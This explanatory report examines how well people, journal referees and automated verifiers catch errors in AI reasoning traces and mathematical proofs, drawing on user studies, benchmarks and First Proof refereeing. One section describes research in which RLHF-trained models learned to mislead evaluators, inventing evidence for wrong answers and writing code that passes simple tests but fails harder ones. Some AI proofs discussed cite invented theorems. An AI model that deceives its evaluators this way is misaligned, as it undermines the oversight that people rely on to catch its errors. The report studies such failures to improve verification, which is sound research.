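| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
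| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In the paper's figures, people who saw the traces accepted more right answers than people who saw no reasoning, but they accepted wrong answers at the same rate as that group. They also separated right from wrong answers as well as people who read arguments for and against. These figures don't support the abstract's claims that traces made people accept more answers whether they were right or wrong, and that only arguments for and against helped people tell them apart. People who read arguments for and against did accept the fewest wrong answers, which matters when a wrong answer is harmful.

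All of these differences are uncertain because each percentage comes from about 100 judgments and could easily be off by ten points. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests. Another study provides evidence for the pattern described in the abstract. According to Palod and colleagues, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, found that explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones.

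Participants accepted more answers when they found the raw trace helpful, but they were no better at judging whether those answers were correct. After each problem, they said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. When they found a raw trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

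*Explaining Too Much?* studied a different kind of misplaced confidence, people's confidence in their own work. The 559 participants each worked on ten logic problems of the kind used in American law-school admissions, with help from a model that got five of the ten right. One group saw only the model's answers, another also saw a summary of its reasoning, and the third saw the full traces.

| Average per person | Answer only | Answer and summary | Full trace |
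|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Own estimate of problems solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| User experience (−3 to 3) | 0.81 | 1.12 | 1.19 |

GPT-5 produced the answers both with and without a summary, so comparing those is cleaner than comparing either with full traces. The summary raised trust and made the experience more pleasant, but it did not affect people's scores. People with full traces solved fewer problems, but the traces themselves may not be the cause, because they came from a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, and people had to press a button to see its answer.

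Fernandes and colleagues found that people who enjoyed the interaction more also overestimated their scores more, but found no such link with trust in the model. They consider this consistent with processing fluency, because people may mistake a pleasant, easy experience for a sign that they are doing well. But this is a correlation, and people rated the experience after the problems, so believing they had done well may have made them enjoy it more. The three groups made nearly the same estimates of their own scores, so people with full traces overestimated more because they solved fewer problems, not because the traces made them more confident.

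Other studies find that people respond to features that have little to do with accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people overestimated how often models were right and seemed to judge an explanation's accuracy by its length. Lim and colleagues found that people preferred and trusted reasoning laid out as a plan or as subproblems, but were not very willing to verify it.

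### Evidence that people notice bad reasoning

Readers do respond to flaws, at least in very short texts. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers to simple factual questions, each with a correct or flawed rationale. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The model's answer, "no", was correct, but the flawed rationale began by placing Miami in California. Both versions of this rationale are under 100 words.

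People rated their trust in the information at 4.09 out of 5 when the rationale was correct and 3.81 when it was flawed. They accepted 94% of the answers with correct rationales and 86% of those with flawed ones. Many people evidently noticed that something was wrong, though the study didn't ask them to find the faulty step. In the Miami example, the answer was right in both versions, so someone who rejected it because of the flawed rationale made a mistake. Everyone received a rationale, so the study didn't test how people would respond without one.

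A single sentence about certainty had at least as large an effect on trust. Sun and colleagues ended some rationales with a confident line that gave no new information about the answer, such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", and others with a hesitant one. People accepted 96% of the answers after a confident line, 91% with neither line and 84% after a hesitant one.

An MIT Media Lab study of deceptive explanations for news headlines reports a similar limit on persuasion. Explanations influenced people's beliefs less when they were logically invalid, meaning unrelated to the headline. Irrelevance is a much cruder flaw than one wrong multiplication in a page of correct working.

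### Text that training has made more convincing

The errors in these studies mostly came from researchers' edits or from a model's ordinary mistakes. Training can make a model's errors harder to catch. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second one scores highly. This may make the first model more accurate, or it may only make its answers look more accurate.

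Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge the output of small models before and after RLHF. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, after reading a model's argument for one of them. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it.

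For the passage questions, the reward came either from a model of people's judgments on the same task or from a model of people's general preferences among chatbot responses. For programs, the researchers simulated human approval by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
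| Passage questions, judgments on the same task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs, but the models were barely more accurate. On the passage questions in the first row, evaluators were then wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had tossed a coin.

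The three-minute limit probably made the evaluators easier to mislead. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly 12 to 19 minutes to read. Evaluators therefore had to rely heavily on the model's argument, and the trained models selected or invented evidence to support wrong answers.

Fluency can't explain the result for programs, because training made the programs less readable. The students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the trained model produced programs that passed such tests but failed harder ones. It also made fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. The students' usual checks would miss the remaining errors, even when done carefully.

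In another 2024 paper, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model to write solutions to grade-school problems that a smaller model would accept. In one role the model was rewarded when those solutions were correct, and in the other when they were wrong. As training went on, people working under a time limit became more accurate at judging the solutions meant to be correct and less accurate at judging the deliberately wrong ones. Similar training can therefore make solutions easier or harder to check, depending on what it rewards.

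These results come from older models, and Wen and colleagues used models with only 7 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ today. In the more recent study by Palod and colleagues, the newer and much larger DeepSeek-V3 wrote the one-sided arguments. People accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers with these arguments and 54.2% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But DeepSeek-V3 had only been told to defend each answer, not trained to persuade these readers to accept wrong answers.

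## What do expert referees miss in long mathematical proofs?

Referees for mathematics journals are specialists who may spend months on a text of dozens or even hundreds of pages, whereas most of the people misled in the experiments on fluent prose were non-specialists with only minutes to decide. Later readers sometimes find an error that the referees missed, which shows where it was and how long it went unnoticed. However, a published proof should be easier to check than a raw trace of the same length, because it is tidier.

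### Mathematicians judging short proofs

In 2012, Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock tracked the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they decided whether short purported proofs were valid. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on the formulas. The mathematicians moved back and forth more between consecutive lines, which suggests that they were working out why one line followed from another. The mathematicians still sometimes disagreed about whether a proof was valid.

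The dispute over skimming began with the same recordings. Mathematicians had said in interviews that they first skim a proof for its main idea and then return to the details. Inglis and Alcock doubted this because the first pass took about half of the reading time on average. In a reply, Keith Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos reanalyzed the data and concluded that mathematicians often did skim first. An average can hide skimming, because if one person spends one minute out of five on the first pass and another spends four, the average is half, but the first person probably skimmed. Neither side showed that skimming made anyone miss an error, and with such short texts a reader can go back to any line in a moment.

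In a survey published in 2013, the four researchers asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a short argument for the true statement that the integral of 1/*x* is ln *x* plus a constant. The argument starts from the standard formula for integrating *x*ᵏ, which fails at *k* = −1, and lets *k* approach −1. One objection is that it moves a limit through an integral without justification.

Only about a quarter of the mathematicians called the argument valid, and applied mathematicians did so more often than pure mathematicians. Most of those who accepted it didn't change their minds when they saw an objection other mathematicians had raised. Apparently they had considered the gap acceptable rather than overlooked it.

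### What a referee checks

Journals ask referees to judge whether a result is new and interesting as well as whether it is correct. Line Edslev Andersen interviewed mathematicians about refereeing, and they described checking some parts closely and accepting others because the steps seemed plausible to a specialist. Familiar methods get less scrutiny than unusual ones. In a 2008 article, the number theorist Melvyn Nathanson gave a harsher personal opinion, that many referees read the introduction and the theorems, glance at the proofs and recommend publication if everything seems fine.

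Readers may not check a proof closely after publication either. Mejía-Ramos and Weber surveyed 118 mathematicians at leading American departments in 2014. The mathematicians said they usually read published proofs for insight rather than to check them, and that they considered the reputation of the author and the journal. They also reported testing steps on specific examples, which can expose a false claim without a line-by-line reading.

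These are people's own accounts of what they do. They don't measure how many errors referees miss, since nobody planted errors in the papers and counted how many the referees caught.

### Kempe: two safe steps that fail together

In 1879, Alfred Kempe published an eight-page proof that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring countries differ. He removed one country, colored the others, and recolored parts of the map to free a color for the missing country.

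The error is in the case where the missing country has five neighbors that use all four colors. Suppose that, going around it, they are red, blue, red, green and yellow. Kempe wanted to remove both reds. He swapped red and green throughout the connected patch of red and green countries containing the first red neighbor, then did the same with red and yellow for the second. In the situation he was considering, each swap is safe on its own. But a green country in the first patch can border a yellow country in the second, and making both swaps turns both countries red.

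Kempe's proof of the four color theorem stood for 11 years, until Percy Heawood published a map in 1890 on which the method fails. The theorem is true, but Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken were the first to prove it, using a computer, in 1976. Each of Kempe's two color swaps looks correct on its own, so a reader who carefully checked them separately could still miss the error.

### Voevodsky: a counterexample without a location

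In a 2014 essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, the 2002 Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky described two errors in his own work. One was in a key lemma of a paper he wrote in 1992–93. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it without noticing the error. Voevodsky found it in 1999–2000 while lecturing on the material, as Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. The lemma could not be saved, but a weaker and more complicated one was enough for all its applications.

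The other error lasted longer. Around 1990, Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about ∞-groupoids, algebraic structures that they used to describe shapes. In 1998, Carlos Simpson gave an argument implying that the theorem was false, but he couldn't show which step of their proof was wrong. Voevodsky and Kapranov had considered and rejected a similar criticism, and Voevodsky remained sure that they were right until 2013.

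Simpson had detected an error without locating it. The mistake could have been in the original proof or in his counterexample, and Voevodsky thought that the authors' strong reputations had helped keep the question open. He also concluded that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct.

### Hales: a proof that exhausted its referees

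The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the usual way of stacking oranges. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of about 250 pages, supported by about three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned a panel of 12 referees to review it.

After about four years, the panel reported that it was 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all the computer calculations. It had not found a fatal error. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. More time from the same people was unlikely to help, and the journal published the proof in 2005 anyway.

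Hales settled the doubt by leading a team that rewrote the proof in a formal language. A proof assistant, a program that accepts a step only if it follows from stated rules, then checked it. The team finished in 2014, 16 years after Hales announced the original proof. Hales and colleagues had listed corrections to the original, but the formal proof confirmed the theorem.

### How often are published proofs wrong?

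The computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote in the 1990s that anecdotal evidence suggested as many as a third of papers in mathematics journals contain mistakes, including false theorems. He didn't base this figure on a sample of papers, so it is weak evidence of the actual error rate.

Counting published corrections doesn't solve the problem, because the share of papers with a recorded error is

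recorded share = true share × chance that someone finds and reports the error

Suppose 1% of papers have a recorded error. If people find and report half of all errors, the true share is 2%, but if they report only one in 20, it is 20%. The reporting rate is unknown, and it must vary widely, since a famous theorem has far more readers than a minor lemma. Collections of known errors have the same limitation. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey et al., 2026) collects 109 errors that authors later corrected in 100 papers. The collection is useful for testing automated checkers but provides no information about the papers nobody corrected.

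Two independent checks of the same papers would help estimate how many errors referees miss. If one team finds 20 errors, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the usual estimate of the total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. The teams found 25 between them, so about five remain. But this method assumes that every error is equally easy to find. An error that looks right to every specialist, as Voevodsky's lemma did, would be on neither list and would barely affect the estimate.

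### Second thoughts about AI-written proofs

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems that have been solved but whose solutions their contributors have not yet published. *First Proof* (2026), the February paper that introduced the first ten problems, states that only a human expert can assess the answers at present. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that two models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems in the organizers' own trials, but only two proofs passed expert review. Scientific American reported that experts began to question several credible-looking submissions almost as soon as the official solutions came out.

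The clearest reversal concerns Problem 2. OpenAI released proof attempts for all ten problems on February 14 and at first thought this one was likely correct. Six days later, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it now believed the attempt was wrong, based on the official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. The statement doesn't identify the faulty step. OpenAI still considered at least five other attempts very likely to be correct.

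Confidence in Google DeepMind's solution to Problem 8 fell even though no one found an error. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report that all three outside specialists judged the solution by their AI agent, Aletheia, to be correct. After a mathematician inside the company expressed doubts, the team asked more people, and in the end five of seven accepted the proof and two considered it incomplete. The disputed passage smooths a surface near its corners and then has to extend the smoothing along the edges.

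All seven essentially agreed about the mathematics but differed over whether a proof with such a sketchy passage was "publishable after minor revisions", the standard Feng and colleagues had chosen. The disagreement resembles the one over the calculus argument, but it concerns research mathematics.

This case also shows that a small panel can be unanimous even when a larger panel would disagree. If we picked three of the seven people at random, all three would accept the proof 29% of the time, and if we picked two, both would accept it 48% of the time. *RMA* (2026), which describes another AI system for research mathematics, uses a stricter rule for the first batch. A solution counts as correct only if every assigned expert accepts it, and as inconclusive if they disagree. Under that rule, the Aletheia solution would have gone from correct to inconclusive as the panel grew.

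Specialists can also read assumptions into a text that it doesn't state. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) describes a case in Problem 7, where experts assume by convention that a certain group is linear, although the general definition doesn't guarantee it. The assumption came to light when an automated checker did not make it.

### Where referees found the errors

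In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four AI systems on ten new problems and had the resulting 39 solutions, of up to 12 pages each, formally refereed. Thirty specialists met for two days in June to grade them, without knowing which system had written which. Each solution had two or three referees.

A solution with an error or gap needed only minor revisions if the referee was confident that a competent specialist could fix it without anyone having to check the repair. Otherwise it needed major revisions or deserved rejection. The editors combined the reports into one verdict per solution. They judged 5 solutions essentially flawless, 12 in need of minor revisions, and 3 in need of major revisions, and they rejected 19.

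According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the solutions tended to give great detail on routine parts and little detail on the hardest steps. Some relied on "standard arguments" for a crucial point or cited papers that didn't contain the result. The table gives five examples.

| Problem | System | What was wrong | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, probability | UCLA harness | a central lemma, credited to the literature, is false | referees built a counterexample |
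| 4, geometry | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | a "quoted theorem" is essentially the statement to be proved | the cited paper has no such theorem |
| 4, geometry | Princeton's Momus | two false inequalities on the first page | enlarging the shapes changes the two sides at different rates |
| 5, random processes | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | a result that holds almost everywhere is used as if it held everywhere | knowledge of the cited result |
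| 10, operator algebras | Princeton's Momus | an invented definition | the cited paper is older than the general definition |

The false inequalities were the easiest errors to find. Multiplying all lengths by *c* multiplies one side by *c*⁴ and the other by *c*⁵, so neither inequality can hold at every size. A referee can see this without following the rest of the argument. The error in Problem 5 was much harder to find. It was in the step described as the "key point" in the submission, and the editors thought a non-specialist would have had trouble isolating it.

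In four of the five cases, a reader who checked only whether each line followed from the previous ones could have accepted the proof, because the fault was in something taken from outside it. All three referees of ChatGPT's solution to Problem 4 noticed that the theorem it quoted was invented. A reader who trusted the citation would have found a short, valid deduction from that theorem.

Referees also disagreed about how serious a gap was. A solution to Problem 8 depended on a "fact" that wasn't in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true, spent a lot of time looking for a proof, and debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. The editors rejected the solution. Correct proofs could also be hard to verify. One referee of a flawless solution to Problem 6 called its arguments "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

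Abouzaid named "how hard it is to check these solutions" as one of the main findings, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. The results don't give a miss rate, though, because there was no independent list of the errors in each solution. If all the referees of a proof overlooked the same error, the proof still counts as a pass. The referees also had better conditions than most readers. They were specialists, other experts were in the room to clarify points, and the people who wrote the problems had already written correct solutions of at most eight pages.

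Twelve pages of mathematics may contain several thousand tokens, about as many as a typical trace in the DeltaBench collection, though the mathematics is tidier.

For the third batch, First Proof (2026) tried to reduce the number of wrong proofs that people would have to read. To encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one, it scored correctness from −1 to 1 and a blank answer as 0, so an incorrect proof could now lose points. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) also separated correctness from exposition and attribution, which makes it clearer whether a low score comes from bad mathematics or bad writing.

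Thirty reviewers graded the solutions on October 8 and 9. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. The ProofCouncil system, built by academics, reached that score on nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra on seven. Anthropic's Siege declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right. As *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out, the second batch used different problems and scoring, so its results shouldn't be pooled with these.

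### Checking OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The next day it withdrew three of them, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, which cites Retraction Watch. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, assumptions and citations.

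Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the collection. That figure isn't an error rate, because it includes only problems people found within days, and some of the revisions concerned citations. The three withdrawals show how an error can spread when one manuscript relies on another.

A proof assistant has checked part of the collection. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal version in Lean, a language for such programs. If each family has one main result, roughly 215 main results have not been checked this way. OpenAI acknowledges that results without a formal version could contain problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Where a formal version exists, people still have to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the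 claim in the manuscript.

Reports conflict on whether outside mathematicians have endorsed OpenAI's results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the advisory group OpenAI consulted confirmed them. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed them. The second account is more plausible, since OpenAI consulted the group about how to release the results, and refereeing hundreds of papers would have been a far larger job.

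In the second First Proof batch, thirty people worked for two days on 39 solutions, or about 1.5 days of expert time per solution. At that rate, refereeing 722 manuscripts would take roughly 1,100 days of expert time. Related manuscripts may share arguments, which would save time, but some may be much longer than 12 pages or too poorly written to referee. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

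## How do automated step verifiers work, and how many errors do they find?

Experts can't referee hundreds of AI-written proofs quickly or read every attempt a model makes during training, so developers use step verifiers, which work in four main ways. Process reward models score each step, and critic models describe errors in words. Other systems split a proof into blocks and check each one separately, while formal proof checkers accept only proofs written in a formal language.

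A wrong step in an AI-written solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shows how the first three differ. The solution proves that a certain set can't contain both a number *d* and its negative, −*d*. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all nonzero members of the set have the same sign. That doesn't follow, because the set could contain 1 and −2.

### Process reward models

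A process reward model reads the problem and the solution up to a given step, then returns a score for that step, usually between 0 and 1. Developers train it on solutions with a label for each step. People wrote the labels in PRM800K, a large public collection. To avoid paying for human labels, developers can have a language model continue the solution several times from the step in question and count how many continuations reach the correct answer.

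Pandit and colleagues object that process reward models measure whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is correct. For example, step 3 of the pencil problem is wrong, but the model recovers later. If seven out of ten continuations recovered, the false step would get a label of 0.7. About 20% of the human labels in PRM800K are also wrong, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors by Gupta and Joshi (2026).

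The user sets a threshold, and any step that scores below it is rejected. If the step about signs scores 0.71, a threshold of 0.5 accepts it, while a threshold of 0.8 rejects it, along with any correct step that scores below 0.8. The first rejected step counts as the first error. The score comes with no explanation, so a reader still has to work out what is wrong.

A threshold that works on short solutions may not work on long traces. For DeltaBench, He and colleagues instead flagged every section that scored more than one standard deviation below the average. If the scores followed a normal curve, this rule would flag about 16% of the sections, regardless of how many were wrong.

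### Critic models

A critic model is a general language model prompted to find and explain errors. For the step about signs, a good critic would produce the explanation that the earlier result rules out only opposite pairs, perhaps with 1 and −2 as a counterexample. A weaker critic might accept the step, with the explanation that it follows from the earlier result. A reader can check either explanation.

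How well a model finds errors depends partly on what it is asked to do. Pandit and colleagues asked critic models either to name the first wrong step or to judge every step, in which case the first rejected step counted as the answer. Judging every step raised GPT-5's score for finding the first error from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8. It lowered the scores of some weaker models, including Seed-OSS-36B, which fell from 45.2 to 33.6.

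Critics also improved when they could reason for longer. gpt-oss-120b's score for judging individual steps rose from 61.5 at low reasoning effort to 74.6 at high effort. A majority vote among up to 16 low-effort attempts by the smaller gpt-oss-20b barely helped. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a model gains more from thinking about each step than from making several quick judgments.

### Checking a proof in blocks

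A critic that reads a whole proof has to keep track of all its assumptions. Pseudo-formalization, a method by Barkallah and colleagues, reduces this burden by rewriting the proof as small blocks in ordinary mathematical language. Each block states its premises, its conclusion and the argument that connects them.

The system works in four stages:

1. A language model rewrites the proof in blocks. It may not repair mistakes or add missing arguments, and an optional check compares the rewrite with the original.
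2. The model checks each block separately, assuming that the earlier results it uses are correct.
3. Another call to the model, which the researchers call the calibrator, reviews the reported errors, discards minor objections and matches the rest to places in the original proof.
4. The system can repeat the process and reject the proof if any run finds an error.

In the olympiad solution, the step about signs was in a block beside the result it misused. The system compared the two and correctly rejected the block. The first stage prohibits repairs because a rewrite that fixed the argument would have hidden the error.

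Splitting a proof also limits how much text the model must read at once. If each block has at most *L* characters, including its premises, and blocks are nested at most *D* levels deep, the text needed to check one block is at most about

*L* × (*L* + *D* + 1)

This limit doesn't depend on the number of blocks. In tests on olympiad solutions, the amount of text per check didn't grow with the length of the proof.

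### Formal proof checkers

A formal proof checker such as Lean would reject a step that infers "all nonzero members have the same sign" from "no opposite pairs". Unlike a critic, it can't accept an invalid step because the prose sounds convincing.

The guarantee covers only the formal statement, though. Lean's natural numbers, for example, have no negative values, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. The claim "*a* − *b* is never negative" is true for these numbers but false for integers. If a translator used natural numbers for a claim about integers, Lean could accept a valid proof of a statement that doesn't match the original claim.

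Mismatches like this occur in practice. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that reported 4,833 defects in five formal benchmarks, 398 of them confirmed by mechanical proof. Some statements were true for trivial reasons, and others were impossible to prove. Another system translated answers into formal language before trying to prove them, and only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct.

Failure to produce a formal proof doesn't show the informal proof is wrong either. Lean's libraries may lack the necessary definitions, and Barkallah and colleagues note that formalizing research mathematics can take experts months or years.

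### Early tests

In 2023, language models were poor at locating errors, even ones that people found obvious. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 traces on five kinds of puzzle. In one trace, a model sorting four words alphabetically lost one at the fourth step. People without special expertise labeled four of the five kinds, whose traces averaged 5 to 12 steps, and agreed almost perfectly on the first mistake.

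The best model, GPT-4, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none on only 52.9% of the traces when it answered yes or no for every step. When it had to reason in words about each step, its overall score fell to 43.4%, and its score on one kind of logic puzzle fell from 67.7% to 10.3%. Across models, more elaborate checking led to more false alarms on traces without mistakes. Tyen and colleagues suggest this happens because each additional check gives the model another chance to report an error that isn't there.

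ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2024, applied the test to mathematics. Verifiers later scored well on it, but they scored much lower on harder problems. Pandit and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on their own benchmark, Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B, used as a critic, fell from 58.0 to 2.5.

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested whether verifiers could recognize particular kinds of flaw. The researchers used GPT-4o to insert errors into correct solutions. The altered solutions averaged 13.4 steps. The flaws included contradictions, missing conditions and statements made with unjustified confidence, but also redundant steps, which may be true. The best of 25 models scored 68.8, compared with 83.8 for people, and several process reward models scored about 50.

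DeltaBench used long traces, so it was closer to the task of reading a real one. The best critic, GPT-4-turbo, reached an F1 of 40.8%, averaged over traces. It found 57% of the faulty sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. Reasoning models had no clear advantage over other models, and o1-preview scored 27.0%, well below GPT-4o-mini's 37.8%.

The best process reward model in that test had an F1 of only 29.2% with a fixed cutoff, but its scores were more useful for ranking sections. The section with the lowest score was faulty in 49% of the traces, so a reader with time to check only one section could start there.

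### Newer models and harder proofs

GPT-5 was the best of the 29 models and process reward models that Pandit and colleagues tested on Hard2Verify in 2025. The weaker ones mostly failed by accepting nearly every step as correct.

The more recent *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts read each proof to the end and distinguished fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation. A benchmark that scores only the first error can give a verifier full credit for noticing an early slip, even if it misses a later error that invalidates the proof.

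Kong and colleagues also tested whether a verifier rejected a proof for the right reason. A second model compared the verifier's explanation with the experts' notes, and the second model's assessments agreed with people's 96.7% of the time. The table shows part of the results and the sensitivity and criterion calculated from the first two columns. A higher criterion means a model needs more evidence before it rejects a proof.

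| Model | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason | Sensitivity (*d*′) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
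| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 50.8% | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Most of these models distinguish sound proofs from flawed ones about equally well, but some reject proofs on much less evidence than others. GPT-5.5 rejects almost twice as many flawed proofs as Claude Opus 4.8, but also about six times as many sound ones. Different instructions might therefore narrow the gap. The official ranking doesn't show this similarity because its score favors models that are similarly accurate on sound and flawed proofs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes first with 65.1, just ahead of GPT-5.5 with 64.9, and Claude Opus 4.8 gets 51.0.

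When GPT-5.5 correctly rejected a proof, its explanation was inadequate about a quarter of the time. A person who followed such an explanation might look in the wrong place, find no error there and conclude that the proof was sound.

These proofs are harder to judge than average because Kong and colleagues favored proofs on which an automated verifier had given conflicting results across repeated checks. The tested models are also older than GPT-6 Astra, and current models may do better. On a set of doctoral-level problems, the models among the 11 that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more flawed proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78). But they were not reliably better verifiers overall, because some also rejected many sound proofs.

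Specialized training may improve verifiers. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs. With eight checks per proof, it scored 82.1 on 94 proofs kept out of training, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. Those scores count only the accept-or-reject verdict, and the model may have trained on other proofs of the same problems.

### How much does splitting a proof help?

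Barkallah and colleagues compared pseudo-formalization with a critic that read the original proof, using the same language model for both. One test used 16 proofs from the second First Proof batch, with 24 errors that referees had described. An error counted as found only if the verifier correctly identified both where it was and why it was an error.

| Method, one run with GPT-5.5 | Errors found | Reported errors that were real |
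|---|---|---|
| Critic reading the original proof | 54% | 76% |
| Pseudo-formalization | 66% | 77% |

Pseudo-formalization found about three more of the 24 errors at the same precision. This result is encouraging but far from conclusive, because only three of the 16 proofs were sound and the researchers kept only proofs on which the referees agreed, which are probably easier to judge.

Another test used ArxivMathGradingBench, the collection of 109 errors that mathematicians later corrected in their own papers. After eight runs with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, both methods still missed roughly 40% of these errors, although pseudo-formalization missed fewer than the other method. Both also reported several other errors per paper. The benchmark includes only errors that authors disclosed, so some of these other errors may be real, and the benchmark can't measure an exact false-alarm rate.

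Checking smaller pieces doesn't seem to explain the improvement by itself. On olympiad solutions, Barkallah and colleagues also tried checking each original step separately, with the full solution in view. This method needed six rounds, or about 56 model calls per solution, to find as many errors as the ordinary critic found in one call, though it raised fewer false alarms.

Sun tried a stricter form of step-by-step checking on 21 research-level proofs. For each step, an AI agent writes out the missing details and lists the facts it takes from the proof, the outside results it needs, and the routine background knowledge it uses. It must support every outside result with a proof or a precise source. The agent calls a step flawed only if it can identify a specific mistake, and then rechecks that verdict. If it can neither confirm nor refute a step after repeated attempts, it rejects the proof.

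The table gives averages over three runs. For a flawed proof, the verifier also had to identify a faulty step.

| Verifier | Sound proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.3 | 8 | 15.3 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Strict step-level agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

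The strict agent accepted none of the ten flawed proofs, but with so few, its true false-acceptance rate could be as high as 28%. Simply reading one sentence at a time gave the same total, so there is little evidence that the stricter rules help. The proofs and expert comments were also public. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when simply asked to find flaws, and Sun suspects that it may have seen First Proof material in training.

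The answer key is also questionable. It counts a Problem 8 solution by Google DeepMind's Aletheia as sound, but this is probably the solution that two of seven specialists considered incomplete.

### Which errors do verifiers accept, and which correct steps do they reject?

Polished but false proofs can fool critic models much as they fool people. All three comparison methods in Sun's study repeatedly accepted one of Aletheia's flawed solutions to Problem 7. Two of the flawed proofs presented false mathematical claims in a rigorous style, and the models apparently lacked the subject knowledge to recognize them as false.

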